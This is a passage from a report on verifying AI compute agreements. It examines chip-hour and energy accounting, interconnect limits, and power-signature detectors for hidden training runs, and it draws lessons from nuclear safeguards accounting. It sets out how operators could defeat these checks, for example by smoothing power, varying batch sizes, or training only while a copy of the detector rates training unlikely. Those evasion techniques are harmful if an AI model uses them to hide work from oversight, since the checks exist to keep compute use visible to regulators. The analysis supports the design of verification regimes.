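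If the 20% figure is right, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy the whole example site for 35 days instead of 29. The extra time is a small drawback for an operator trying to fool a classifier, but it makes compute accounting slightly harder to defeat, because the operator has to attribute 35 days of chip-hours to other work that it can substantiate.

### Crediting only efficient work

The chip-hour test already converts declared work into chip-hours at an efficient operator's rate. An agreement could make this rate a rule, so that a site gets credit only for the chip-hours an efficient operator would have needed, whatever the actual operator claims about its own efficiency. The three sites that declared 700 units would then each get credit for 700 chip-hours and have 300 to explain.

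The advantage of this rule is that the verifier doesn't have to judge excuses. Cankaya points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that a technical discrepancy does not show whether evasion or a malfunction caused it. If operators know they can pass anomalies off as malfunctions, checks deter them less. Inefficiency is an especially convenient excuse because many honest sites are inefficient.

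The rule fails if the operator is more efficient than the verifier thought possible. Baker and colleagues suggest also monitoring power patterns, since a new algorithm that improves utilisation might change the pattern. But they acknowledge that an operator might be able to compress a job into fewer chip-hours while preserving its pattern, and they recommend researching whether this is feasible.

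The rule also measures only how efficiently the chips ran the declared job, and the job itself may be wasteful. An operator could train a model far larger than it needs and still achieve a high MFU, because every operation the declared model requires counts as model FLOP.

### Capping repeated operations

For the energy test, Baker and colleagues propose limiting the ratio of hardware FLOP to model FLOP. The verifier would credit the operator with repeated operations up to the cap, and the operator would agree not to exceed it. An operator that repeats nothing could still use the whole allowance for hidden work:

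largest hidden work = (cap − 1) × declared model FLOP

For a declaration of 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, lowering the cap from 1.33 to 1.10 would reduce the number of operations that could be hidden from 6.7 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁵. To keep that number below the EU's threshold, the cap would have to be less than 1.05.

A cap of exactly 1 would leave no allowance, but Baker and colleagues expect it to make training substantially less efficient. It should barely reduce the efficiency of inference.

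In training, a strict cap conflicts with the rule that credits only efficient work. The cap assumes the highest achievable MFU and the rule assumes no repeated operations, but operators often achieve a high MFU by repeating operations. Baker and colleagues note that the two assumptions are inconsistent for training but compatible for inference. Few training sites could satisfy a verifier that required both.

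The cap is also hard to enforce because an electricity meter does not count operations. The verifier would have to measure the ratio by re-running part of the job with the operator's original code. A cap also does not address idle chips.

### The menu of options

An operator can also exaggerate how wastefully it assigns jobs to servers. In Baker and colleagues' two-server example from the energy test, the first server could have done 100 FLOP of workload A or 200 of B, and the second 200 of A or 100 of B. This "menu of options" allows four declarations.

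| First server | Second server | Total A | Total B | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| A | B | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| B | A | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| B | B | 0 | 300 | 300 |

The dishonest operator does 200 FLOP of each workload but declares only 100 of each, which hides half of its work.

Baker and colleagues propose accepting only declarations that are approximately Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other assignment would have produced more of one workload without producing less of the other. This rules out the declaration of 100 and 100, because swapping the jobs would have produced 200 and 200. The operator has only 200 FLOP of results for each workload, so it can't substantiate either declaration that includes 300 FLOP of a single workload. It therefore has to declare all 400. Baker and colleagues call this remedy incentive-compatible. An honest operator that wants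 the most from its servers would choose an efficient assignment anyway.

At a real site, the verifier would have to compare the declared schedule with the best possible one across thousands of servers and many kinds of work. Honest schedules also fall short of the best for ordinary reasons, such as a server being under repair when a suitable job arrives. The verifier would therefore have to allow some tolerance, and on the example site a tolerance of 10% would amount to about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation. The problem should be smaller at a site with identical servers because there is less to gain from swapping jobs between them.

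### Checking the code for pointless computation

Reading the code can expose waste that the efficiency rules miss, such as an oversized model or a second task inside the declared one. Baker and colleagues propose structural checks that would restrict most of the training code to a few recognised functions. For example, they suggest that the rule for updating the model's parameters should fit in fewer than 10,000 characters of Python. The verifier could then concentrate on the part that runs the model forward and measures its error, where the operator has the most freedom.

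Code that is easy to check may be slow, so operators may have to submit two versions. The verifier would check the program's structure in one version and count operations in the other, which should run at the claimed original speed. Baker and colleagues propose comparing the outputs to confirm that they are similar enough. But similar outputs would not prove that the fast version did nothing else, so the verifier should also ask the operator to explain any large difference in the number of operations.

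Pointless work may also come from the data. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether the mix of tokens looks normal, measuring how well an existing model predicts the data, and tracing samples back to their source. They designed these checks to find malicious data, but the checks would probably also catch crude filler. Synthetic data would be harder to judge because it can legitimately look unusual.

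No test can settle whether a computation has a purpose. A verifier could remove a suspicious component from the model and see whether the results change, but researchers often train components that turn out not to help. Mathematical proofs can establish that a program behaves in certain ways, but they severely constrain how engineers write it. Baker and colleagues also suggest keeping programs for later analysis, so that an operator planning a violation over several years would have to worry about tests developed in the meantime or afterwards.

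### Running the declared work on reference equipment

A verifier can test claimed waste more directly by re-running the declared work. Suppose an operator says inefficient code is why it gets only 0.70 units per chip-hour, but the same code achieves 1.00 on the verifier's reference chips. The operator then needs another explanation, such as network delays or breakdowns, which should have left records.

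If the code also achieves only 0.70 on the reference chips, the result is less informative, because it has two possible explanations. The waste may be part of the design, in which case the verifier has to examine the code. Or the operator may have run a faster version that gives the same results, then submitted the slow code. Hashes of the saved models would match either way, so they would not reveal the substitution. To guard against it, the verifier could also time its own well-optimised program on the same job and assume the operator needed only the shorter of the two times.

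Reference equipment can also help check energy use. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a re-run uses the data that the declared job processed, so the verifier does not have to guess how much energy that data required. Much of this benefit is lost if the verifier does not know the original clock speed. Baker and colleagues add that the reference chips need protection against backdoors, because a manufacturer on the operator's side might otherwise supply chips that give misleading measurements.

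### Comparing the equipment with the declared use

To recognise an over-equipped site, the verifier has to look at the hardware. Large training runs link thousands of chips through fast connections, but Scher and Thiergart say that dozens to low hundreds of linked chips are enough for efficient inference. They propose dividing a site into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and only slow ones between groups.

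The calculation uses Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters. In the most common way of spreading training over many groups, each group has its own copy of the model and exchanges corrections with the others after every batch of data. With 16-bit numbers, each group sends and receives about 810 GB every 6.2 seconds. Text inference only requires sending tokens in and out.

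| Traffic in each direction, per group of 128 chips | Rate |
|---|---|
| Text inference | 85 KB/s |
| Suggested limit | 125 KB/s |
| Training with far less communication | 13.1 MB/s |
| Ordinary training | 131 GB/s |

The figure of 13.1 MB/s is based on the assumption that developers learn to exchange corrections 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold. Even then, the suggested limit would make training about 100 times slower. Another method splits the model between groups and passes intermediate results from one group to the next. Scher and Thiergart calculate that this method would process 12.5 tokens per second under the limit, compared with 2.6 million per second in Llama's training.

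A group could still train a small model by itself. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, 128 H100-class chips would perform about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 4% of the EU's threshold.

A link limit works however efficient the operator is, and even if its declaration is incomplete. In the earlier example of a site that spent half its time on inference, a cautious verifier could not rule out that 72 million chip-hours had gone to hidden training. If all the inference chips were in groups with slow external links, the operator could not easily have used those hours for one large training run, even if the verifier never learned how efficiently the chips had worked.

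The limit would be inconvenient, however. Loading the 405-billion-parameter model into a group would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would allow occasional periods of fast transfer, perhaps every 48 hours. Image and video services might need more bandwidth than the limit allows. The chips could also still generate synthetic data for training elsewhere, because this is inference and needs little communication.

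Progress in distributed training is a bigger threat to this approach. Scher and Thiergart base their assumption of less frequent exchanges on research that mostly used models with about a billion parameters or fewer, and the compression result came from fine-tuning an existing model. They describe their adjustment as rough. Harack and colleagues make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to train large models across many data centres with minimal loss of efficiency. If this happens, fast links will no longer be a reliable sign of training capacity, and any fixed limit may soon be out of date.

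Without an agreed limit, training-grade links at an inference site are weak evidence, because the operator may have bought a standard cluster or may plan to train there later. Chips designed only for inference would be a clearer signal, but Scher and Thiergart mention that someone has already shown how to train on one of Amazon's inference chips. They think inference-only chips would have to be deliberately bad at training, and that developing them could take one to four years.

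### Research, fast services and less skilled operators

The main objection to efficiency rules is that they penalise honest work that is inefficient for good reasons. Research, for example, involves failed experiments and debugging. An agreement could exempt some research chip-hours from the usual standard. But each 1% of the example site's chip-hours provides 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation, so an allowance of more than about 3% could hide a run at the EU's threshold. For a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the allowance could be about ten times larger. Alternatively, researchers could run small experiments on groups of chips with slow external links, where inefficiency matters less.

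Services that answer quickly also sacrifice throughput. An operator could falsely claim to make this sacrifice and use the chip-hours it saved for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues hope that the sacrifice will have little effect on energy efficiency, be visible in the measurements, or be possible to confirm from the customer's side. Checking from the customer's side looks the most promising for public services, because a verifier could open ordinary accounts and time the answers. This would not work for services that only the operator's own staff can use.

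The technical help that Baker and colleagues propose for less skilled operators could also provide some evidence about whether the inefficiency is real. Accepting the help lets an honest operator get more work from its chips, but it risks exposing an operator that is only pretending to be inefficient. A refusal is weak evidence of pretence, though, because an honest operator may not want outside engineers to see its code.

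Efficiency rules could also discourage safety work. Casper, Bailey and Schreier argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that accounting standards should reduce opportunities for gaming without discouraging responsible risk mitigation. For example, an operator might run a second model to screen the first one's answers. This adds computation without producing more answers, so a rule that credited only answers would treat it as waste. The verifier should instead count the screening as declared work, but require the operator to substantiate it like any other job.

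## Telling training from other work by its power pattern

The ratios measure only the amount of work, so an operator can account for all its chip-hours and electricity and still pass off training as inference. Chip-hours labelled as inference are especially useful for hiding training because a verifier expects little work from them. In the earlier example of a site that spent half its chip-hours on inference, training at an MFU of 40% in those hours would perform 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about four times as much as inference would. If the operator could forge the inference records, the chip-hour ratio would look normal.

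Baker and colleagues' Option C tries to close this gap by looking at how the chips behaved during each hour:

chip-hours accounted for = chip-hours whose physical signature matches the declared workload

A physical signature is a pattern that a kind of work leaves in something measurable, such as power draw or data traffic over time. The verifier could learn what signature to expect from a declared workload by running the same workload on similar chips in a trusted cluster, or the operator could calculate it from a model of the workload. The verifier still has to confirm the declared workload by another method, such as re-running samples.

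Option C does not need an assumed utilisation. An honest operator with slow training code still gets credit for every hour if its chips show the expected pattern. For the same reason, Option C gives little information about how much work the chips did in those hours.

### The rhythm of training

In each iteration of a large training run, every chip processes its share of the data, then the chips exchange their corrections to the model. None can start the next iteration until the exchange is complete. Power draw is high during the computation and lower during the exchange. Because all the chips keep the same schedule, the whole site's power draw rises and falls, typically about once a second.

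*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), by Ko and Zhu, models this cycle to study its effects on the electricity grid. In the model, computation takes up 55–80% of each cycle, and power drops by about 30% during the exchange. For the example site's 140 MW computing load, that would be a 42 MW swing. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes equipment to smooth these swings, describes much deeper ones, in which large clusters can shed 80–95% of their load in a fraction of a second, every few seconds.

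Inference has a less regular power pattern. Requests arrive at random, and the serving software adds and removes them at every step, so the steps vary in length and power. The fluctuations may be as large as those of training, but they are spread over many frequencies.

A meter at the edge of the site can record only slow patterns. According to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), a chip can change its power within microseconds, but its power supply prevents the site's load from changing in less than roughly 50 milliseconds. The meter can therefore record a one-second cycle, but it misses most of the faster changes that a probe on the chip could record.

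### Finding the rhythm at a facility meter

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* tests whether a verifier could find this rhythm with a meter outside the operator's control. In the study's simulated power data, one main job takes 90% of the site's peak AI power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on much less data.) The main job is either training or inference, and the test has to determine which from a five-minute recording.

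A real training run does not keep perfect time. A faulty chip or a congested network can slow every iteration for hours, and a test that looks for a peak at one fixed frequency then fails. The study therefore borrows a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a wandering tone. It divides the recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and calculates how far each of 23 frequencies stands out from the typical level in that frame. It then searches for the path through the frames with the highest score:

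score = (sum of contrasts along the path − penalty × total change in frequency) ÷ number of frames

The contrast is the logarithm of the ratio of the power at one frequency to the median power across the band. The penalty stops the path from jumping between unrelated bursts of noise. A training rhythm produces a strong, slowly changing path, but inference normally doesn't.

The tracker detected at least 96% of undisguised training recordings, even when the rhythm wandered widely, with the alarm level set so that 1% of inference recordings would exceed it. When the rhythm wandered moderately, the tracker detected all of them, while a test for a fixed frequency detected only 23%.

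The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Averaging over a full second had almost the same effect because the rise and fall within each cycle cancelled out. These requirements are modest for a meter, but they rule out ordinary billing data.

A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute recording would still produce about three false alarms a day. For longer observation, the study converts each score into *p*, the share of inference recordings that score at least as high, and then into a factor:

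factor = 1 ÷ (2√*p*)

The rule multiplies a running total by each new recording's factor and raises an alarm when the total exceeds 1,000. A recording with a *p* of 1% multiplies the total by 5, so five such recordings in a row would be enough to raise an alarm. An ordinary inference recording usually lowers the total. In 2,000 simulated days without a main training run, the rule raised three false alarms.

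### What could defeat a facility meter

Nobody has checked these results against a real site, which is their biggest weakness. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* says that confirming such signatures would require data that facility owners keep private. The training half of the simulation uses published measurements, but the researchers built the inference half themselves, based on how serving software schedules requests, and did not compare it with recordings.

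Some inference is also regular. Servers that only process prompts, or that work through a large batch of questions offline, may repeat similar steps at a steady rate. The researchers tested three more elaborate classifiers on five simulated loads that had a training-like rhythm but did not train a model. One was inference with requests arriving at regular intervals. The classifiers labelled all five as training in at least 97% of recordings. An alarm therefore shows that something on the site had a steady rhythm, and the verifier still has to find out what it was.

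Honest operators may also remove the rhythmic power swings for reasons unrelated to verification. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) explains that the swings can endanger both the grid and the site's own equipment. The paper describes a program that draws up to 800 W to even out the load, and reports that the program completely eliminated the swings on a real training cluster.

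A battery could also flatten the load, but the verifier could put its meter between the battery and the chips, where the rhythm would still be present. Moving the meter would not help against smoothing software that runs on the chips. However, a power chart with no visible pulses might still contain a faint rhythm. In the simulation, the tracker caught every run when the operator partly filled the low-power phases with other activity. An obvious next test would be to run the tracker on data from a smoothed cluster.

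The tracker is most useful at sites that declare only inference. If a site may train models, the verifier expects a training rhythm and cannot tell from it whether the run is the declared one or how large it is. Measuring the run's size would require the energy total, which sets only a loose limit on hidden compute when the operator can choose how to run the work.

If a developer spreads one training run over several sites, the sites' power use may fluctuate together. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (Chaudhary, Tiwari et al., 2026) proposes looking for this in the readings that grid operators already collect from substations. The proposed measure is the share of the variation across substations that follows a single common pattern. This share would be about a third for three unrelated sites and 100% for three perfectly synchronised ones.

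They tested the method on a simulated grid, using readings taken once a second. That is too slow to capture a one-second training cycle, and they describe synchronised episodes lasting 10–30 seconds. They also describe the exchange between chips as a spike in power, whereas Ko and Zhu model it as a drop. The method might reveal that several sites were working together, but a verifier should first establish which pattern real training produces.

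### Measurements on real chips

Several research groups have taken measurements from real chips instead of simulating a facility. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe to the power cables of an H200. Kimpson's experiment with a similar probe was closer to Option C. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) instead used counters built into the chips. The table compares these studies with the simulation.

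| Study | Data | Sensor | Undisguised work | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | Simulated facility | Verifier's meter | At least 96% of training recordings caught | 87% of runs caught within a day |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Measured on one chip | Verifier's probe | 97% of all recordings classified correctly | 48–88% of recordings caught, or at least 98% with an added rule |
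| Kimpson | Measured on one chip | Verifier's probe | At least 99.9% of training recordings caught | At least 99.9% of recordings caught |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Measured on nine chip types, with up to eight chips together | Counters on the operator's chips | 98.2% accuracy, including disguised work | 43–87% of recordings caught |

The studies used different workloads, disguises and definitions of success, so their percentages don't form a ranking. Most of the results on disguises are for ones that the researchers left out when they built the detector.

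**Current probes.** A chip training alone has no other chips to wait for, so its signature comes from a different part of the training cycle. Gargiulo and Kulp found that training stood out most during the optimiser update, when the chip adjusts the model's parameters. This stage, which inference lacks, mostly moves data to and from memory, so it draws less power than the calculations before and after it.

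The researchers made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, then tested their classifier on models that were not in its training data. The probe took about 10 million readings a second, but accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 readings a second. The inference recordings covered only prompt processing, not the token-by-token generation that takes up much of a chatbot's computing time.

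The disguise that was hardest to detect used LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The operator hid short LoRA updates in a long stream of inference, with each update taking up only about 1% of a recording. Gargiulo and Kulp then added a rule to flag a brief, deep dip in power, which raised detection to at least 98%. They designed this rule after studying the disguise, so it may work less well against disguises they have not studied.

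Kimpson's detector learned only from recordings of declared work, with no examples of training. In a day of test recordings, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden in inference. The episodes lasted between five seconds and four minutes, and the median detection delay was three seconds.

The designers of such a detector don't need to predict how an operator will cheat, but they do need recordings of everything the operator is allowed to do. When Kimpson left prompt processing out of the recordings, the detector flagged all of it. In another test, using a reference taken from a few minutes of one day's token generation, the detector flagged 29% of token generation on other days. An alarm also indicates only that work was undeclared, not that it was training, since the detector reacted just as strongly to scientific computing.

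The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, most of which was idling. This is too little data to estimate the rate reliably, but the same rate on each of 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A large training run would trigger thousands of monitors at once, so a verifier could look for clusters of alarms. Kimpson tested only one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, so it is unclear how well this would work.

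Classifiers may also fail when the workload changes. Kimpson applied Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers to his own recordings from the same type of chip. The version built with examples of disguised training labelled all prompt processing as training. The version built without those examples mislabelled prompt processing only 2.4% of the time, but it missed the training in every recording from one run in which training and inference shared the chip. A verifier therefore could not assume that a detector that is highly accurate in one laboratory would work at another site.

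Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide to their operator, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic, sampled once a second. They collected about 117 chip-hours of data from 1,404 runs. Their classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training work as training.

They then alternated between inventing disguises and improving the classifier over five rounds, covering 20 families of disguise. The classifier caught an average of 95.2% of training under disguises it had not seen, excluding attacks designed with knowledge of its inner workings. It caught at least 99.6% when the disguised job ran on several chips, which is encouraging because large training runs always do. The most damaging attacks used a copy of the classifier. For example, the operator could train only while the copy rated training as unlikely, and switch to other work when the rating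 rose.

All of these results depend on counter readings that have not been tampered with. An operator that controls the chip's software could send the verifier old readings from permitted work, and a better classifier would not detect the substitution. Rahman and Tajdari would therefore need hardware that protects the readings and signs them before they leave the chip. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) tries to avoid this dependence by giving the chip timed puzzles and checking whether it has spare capacity to answer them, but does not measure the method's error rates.

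*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a 2026 workshop paper, used a single chip's power readings to learn the pattern of permitted training instead of permitted inference. A detector fitted only to readings from Llama models also recognised the training of Qwen models, another family of language models. Inference and the training of an image classifier clearly differed from the learned pattern, while BERT, an older type of language model, was near the boundary. The pattern seems to hold across similar models, but a verifier should be careful about applying it to new designs.

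### What a disguise costs

In the facility simulation, only one of eight ways of rescheduling the work hid a large share of training from the tracker. In that one, the operator varied how much data the chips processed in each iteration, so the iterations no longer took similar amounts of time. The chips stayed busy, but the model learned less per token from very large batches.

The researchers measured this loss by training a model with 30 million parameters. One version of the disguise needed 267% more compute to reach the same result, and the tracker still detected every simulated run within six hours. A better version needed 93% more, or 81% after the researchers tuned the training settings. The tracker detected 44% of these runs within an hour and 87% within a day. Nearly all of the remaining 13% would probably have gone undetected however long the verifier watched.

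An operator could probably do better than 13%. The simulation gave each run a random iteration rate, but runs at about 0.9 to 1.3 iterations a second were much harder to detect than slower ones, and an operator that knew this could aim for that range. The overhead might be higher or lower for a large model, since nobody has measured it at that scale.

Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises reduced training speed by 28–69%, so the same training would take 39–226% more chip time. Some of that time might not be wasted, because several of the disguises mixed training with inference, and an operator with real customers could use their requests for the inference. Even so, all the measured overheads are well above Scher and Thiergart's guess of about 20%.

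### Using patterns and ratios together

This overhead makes a disguised run harder to hide from the chip-hour test. To hide an undisguised training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the operator would have to attribute 32% of the example site's chip-hours to other work. If the disguise needed 93% more compute to produce a model of the same quality, that share would rise to 63%. Smoothing software similarly makes a run harder to hide from the energy-ratio test, because it uses electricity without adding to the declared work, but it would also give the operator a plausible excuse for the extra electricity.

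A ratio can also reveal false declarations that leave the power pattern unchanged. If an operator understates how much data it used to train a declared model, every chip-hour still has the expected power pattern, but the chip-hour ratio is low.

Conversely, the pattern helps explain a low ratio. Suppose an inference site has 30% of its chip-hours unexplained. If power readings from those hours show idle chips or a steady training rhythm, the verifier learns much more than it could from the total. The absence of a rhythm would be weaker evidence that the site did no training, especially if the site smooths its power.

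Both tests could miss a small run when applied to a whole site. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP spread over 90 days would need only about 3,250 of the example site's 100,000 chips, or about 3%. The chip-hour test is too imprecise to detect a gap that small, and the simulation did not test a main training run that used less than a fifth of the site's AI power. Metering each rack would make the pattern test more useful here, because the run would fully occupy about 100 racks and its rhythm would be a large part of each of their readings instead of a small part of the site's total.

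## Deciding when a gap is an alarm: the method of nuclear safeguards

Even when a site's operator reports honestly, there will be some gap between expected and declared compute, because no verifier knows a site's efficiency exactly. The verifier therefore needs an alarm threshold, the gap above which it opens an investigation. Nuclear inspectors have used such thresholds since the 1970s, at plants where the recorded and measured stocks of plutonium never quite agree.

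### Balancing the material

The IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency, inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. A plant periodically takes stock of everything it holds, usually once a year. For the time between two stocktakings, the agency's safeguards glossary defines material unaccounted for (MUF) as

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

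The first three terms give the amount that should be present according to the plant's records, and the last is the amount the plant measured. If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg, ships 980 kg and then measures 115 kg, its MUF is 5 kg. A negative MUF is an apparent gain of material.

When the material is countable items, such as complete fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and any other value needs an explanation. Plants that handle powders and liquids almost never get zero, because every weighing and chemical analysis has some error and material also collects in pipes and waste. Inspectors combine the measurement errors of all four terms into a standard deviation, σ, which describes how far MUF typically is from zero when nothing is missing. The IAEA's expected values of σ, which date from the 1970s, range from 0.2% of the material for uranium enrichment to 1% for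 plutonium reprocessing and 25% for waste stores.

The agency also has to decide how large a loss would matter. It uses the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. If someone removes that much separated plutonium at once, the agency aims to detect it within a month.

### The 3.3σ rule

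Inspectors start by assuming that nothing is missing, in which case MUF follows a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation σ. Because they are looking for diversion, they care only about losses, so they use a one-sided test and raise an alarm only when MUF is large and positive. With an alarm threshold of 1.645σ, 5% of balances with nothing missing will trigger a false alarm.

Now suppose that someone has removed an amount *L*. The distribution keeps its width, but its centre moves from zero to *L*. For 95% of it to lie above the threshold, the centre must be another 1.645σ higher:

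L = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

A loss of 1.645σ, equal to the threshold itself, would raise an alarm only half the time.

Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) report in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* that the IAEA's outside advisers recommended a detection probability of 90–95% and a false-alarm rate below 5%. Both figures are choices. The agency's glossary uses 1% as its example of a false-alarm rate, and at that rate a loss must be at least 3.97σ to be detected with 95% probability.

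False alarms interrupt a plant's work, and Kuperman and colleagues warn that too many may lead operators to ignore the alarms or switch off the equipment. Lyman, one of Kuperman's two co-authors, had earlier put more weight on missed diversions. In *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005), he argues that people have accepted occasional false alarms at airports since the attacks of September 2001, and that plutonium plants deserve the same strictness.

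A test that detects 95% of losses can still produce mostly false alarms when losses are rare. Suppose inspectors close 10,000 balances, and 100 of them contain a loss of 3.29σ. The test detects 95 of those losses but also raises about 495 false alarms among the other 9,900 balances, so only 16% of the alarms are real. An alarm at this threshold can justify a closer look, but it is poor grounds for an accusation.

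### A plant that handles tonnes of plutonium

The best-known application of the rule concerns Rokkasho, a Japanese plant built to dissolve spent reactor fuel and extract the plutonium. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), whose experts toured the site before it opened, gave its capacity as 800 tons of spent fuel a year, containing up to 8 tons of plutonium. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had analysed the plant in 1990. As Lyman recounts, Miller took an uncertainty of 1% and one stocktaking a year, and found that the smallest loss the plant could expect to detect was 246 kg. Working backwards, this implies an annual throughput of about 7,500 kg:

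σ = 1% × 7,500 kg = 75 kg, and 3.29σ ≈ 246 kg

That is more than 30 significant quantities. With the same σ, a loss of 8 kg would raise an alarm about 6% of the time, barely more often than with no loss. To detect 8 kg with 95% probability, the plant would need to reduce σ to 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of its throughput.

Smaller plants have the same problem to a lesser degree. An analysis in the files of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, found that inspectors could not meet their goals for detecting slow diversion at a plant handling 1,500 kg of plutonium a year unless its designers added features to help them. If σ is 1% of the plutonium handled in a year, 3.29σ for such a plant is 49 kg. The amount needed for a bomb is fixed, but σ grows with the amount of material the plant handles. The same applies to AI sites, because σ grows as a site adds chips while the legal threshold stays at 10²⁵ FLOP.

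The agency acknowledged that it could not reliably detect 8 kg at large plants. For a time it used a relaxed goal based on 3.29σ, which Kuperman and colleagues criticise as lowering the standard to whatever the instruments could meet. Lyman could not find the relaxed goal in later editions of the agency's documents, and suspects that dropping it hid an embarrassing number. The criticism seems fair, but readers could at least learn from the relaxed goal how much material could disappear unnoticed. A verifier of AI sites should publish the equivalent figure.

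### Missing plutonium at Tokai and Sellafield

In the best-documented cases, a large discrepancy had a mundane cause that took years to establish. Lyman describes a fuel factory at Tokai in Japan that opened in 1988. Plutonium powder stuck to the inside of its gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle the material, and by 1994 the MUF had reached about 69 kg. The operator had instruments for measuring the powder in place, but their uncertainty was about 15%, or 10 kg. Even if all the missing plutonium was probably in the gloveboxes, inspectors could not rule out, with 95% confidence, a loss of 8 kg.

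The inspectors wanted the operator to cut the gloveboxes open. It resisted until a campaign group made the discrepancy public, then spent $100 million cleaning out the old equipment and installing new gloveboxes. In November 1996, the operator announced that the MUF was below 10 kg.

A reprocessing plant at the same site had a larger discrepancy. In January 2003, Japan admitted that since 1977 the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than it had supposedly received, a shortfall of nearly 3%. A few months later, Japan attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the metal tubes that had held the fuel and 29 kg to radioactive decay. That left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubts that anyone could have known these amounts so precisely, since plutonium in waste is hard to measure.

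At the THORP reprocessing plant at Sellafield in Britain, a gap in the accounts came from a real leak. A pipe spilled 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel, containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium by Lyman's account. Although the pipe fed one of the tanks in which the plant measured incoming material, nobody noticed the loss for about eight months. The accounting staff gave the first warning in March 2005, when they saw that the measured amounts no longer matched what should have arrived. It took another month to confirm the leak.

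THORP is evidence both for and against accounting. The material balance revealed a loss that several faulty safety indicators had missed, but far too late to meet a one-month detection goal, even though the plant's operator and European inspectors had described its near-real-time accounting as fully operational. The loss was also 24 significant quantities, so the case is weak evidence about whether accounting can detect a loss of one significant quantity.

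### Seals, cameras and more frequent balances

Inspectors compensate for weak balances by watching the material between measurements. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, and a camera shows whether anyone has moved it, so inspectors do not have to measure its contents again on every visit. Kuperman and colleagues give the examples of seals on tanks of liquid plutonium and cameras over spent fuel pools. But neither device can cover the pipes, valves and pumps that make up much of a reprocessing plant, and Kuperman and colleagues regard both as a supplement to accounting. A broken seal does not necessarily mean that material is missing, according to the IAEA, so inspectors measure the material to find out.

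They can also close the balance more often. In one week, Rokkasho would process about 144 kg of plutonium. If the only errors were in measuring that flow, σ would be 1.4 kg and 3.29σ would be 4.7 kg, less than a significant quantity. This agrees with Miller's finding that weekly balances could detect the sudden removal of 8 kg. But Lyman points out that a full stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week. The plant would therefore have to estimate the material inside running equipment, which would bring back some of the error.

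Weekly balances are much less effective against someone who removes a little at a time. If each week's error is random and independent, the errors partly cancel and total about 10 kg over a year (1.4 kg × √52). If every week has the same error, perhaps because a tank is miscalibrated, the errors total the original 75 kg. The IAEA calls these random and systematic errors, and notes that repeating a measurement reduces only the random kind.

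The design of Rokkasho's safeguards also depended on full cooperation between the agency, Japan and the operator, which the team that developed them called the most important factor. The inspectors share a laboratory with the operator they are checking. Lyman infers that even an advanced system would probably fail if the operator were hostile, which is the case an AI verifier has to plan for.

### Plutonium per megawatt-day

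Nuclear safeguards also use a ratio very similar to the one in the energy test for AI chips. A reactor makes plutonium when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and those neutrons come from the same fissions that produce the reactor's heat. An inspector who knows how much heat a reactor has produced can therefore estimate how much plutonium it has made.

The approximate ratio of plutonium to heat follows from physics. A megawatt-day of heat is 8.64 × 10¹⁰ joules, and each fission releases about 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, so a megawatt-day requires about 2.7 × 10²¹ fissions. If each fission led to one new plutonium atom, the reactor would make about 1.1 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day. Reactors that burn natural uranium make slightly less, and a common rule of thumb is 1 gram. At that rate, a 40 MW reactor would make a significant quantity in 200 days at full power.

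The IAEA describes two instruments that help with this estimate. One counts neutrons outside the reactor's shielding to track its power level. The other, which inspectors use mainly at research reactors, measures the temperature and flow of the cooling water to calculate the heat produced. Its readings can show whether the operator has irradiated undeclared material, or whether the reactor could have made a substantial amount of plutonium.

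The ratio is useful because an operator can change it very little. Each fission of uranium-235 releases about 2.4 neutrons on average, and one of them has to cause the next fission. At most 1.4 remain to make plutonium, which limits production to about 1.5 grams per megawatt-day. An AI operator has far more freedom, since the energy per operation on the A100 varied by a factor of about 25.

### The precision needed at the example site

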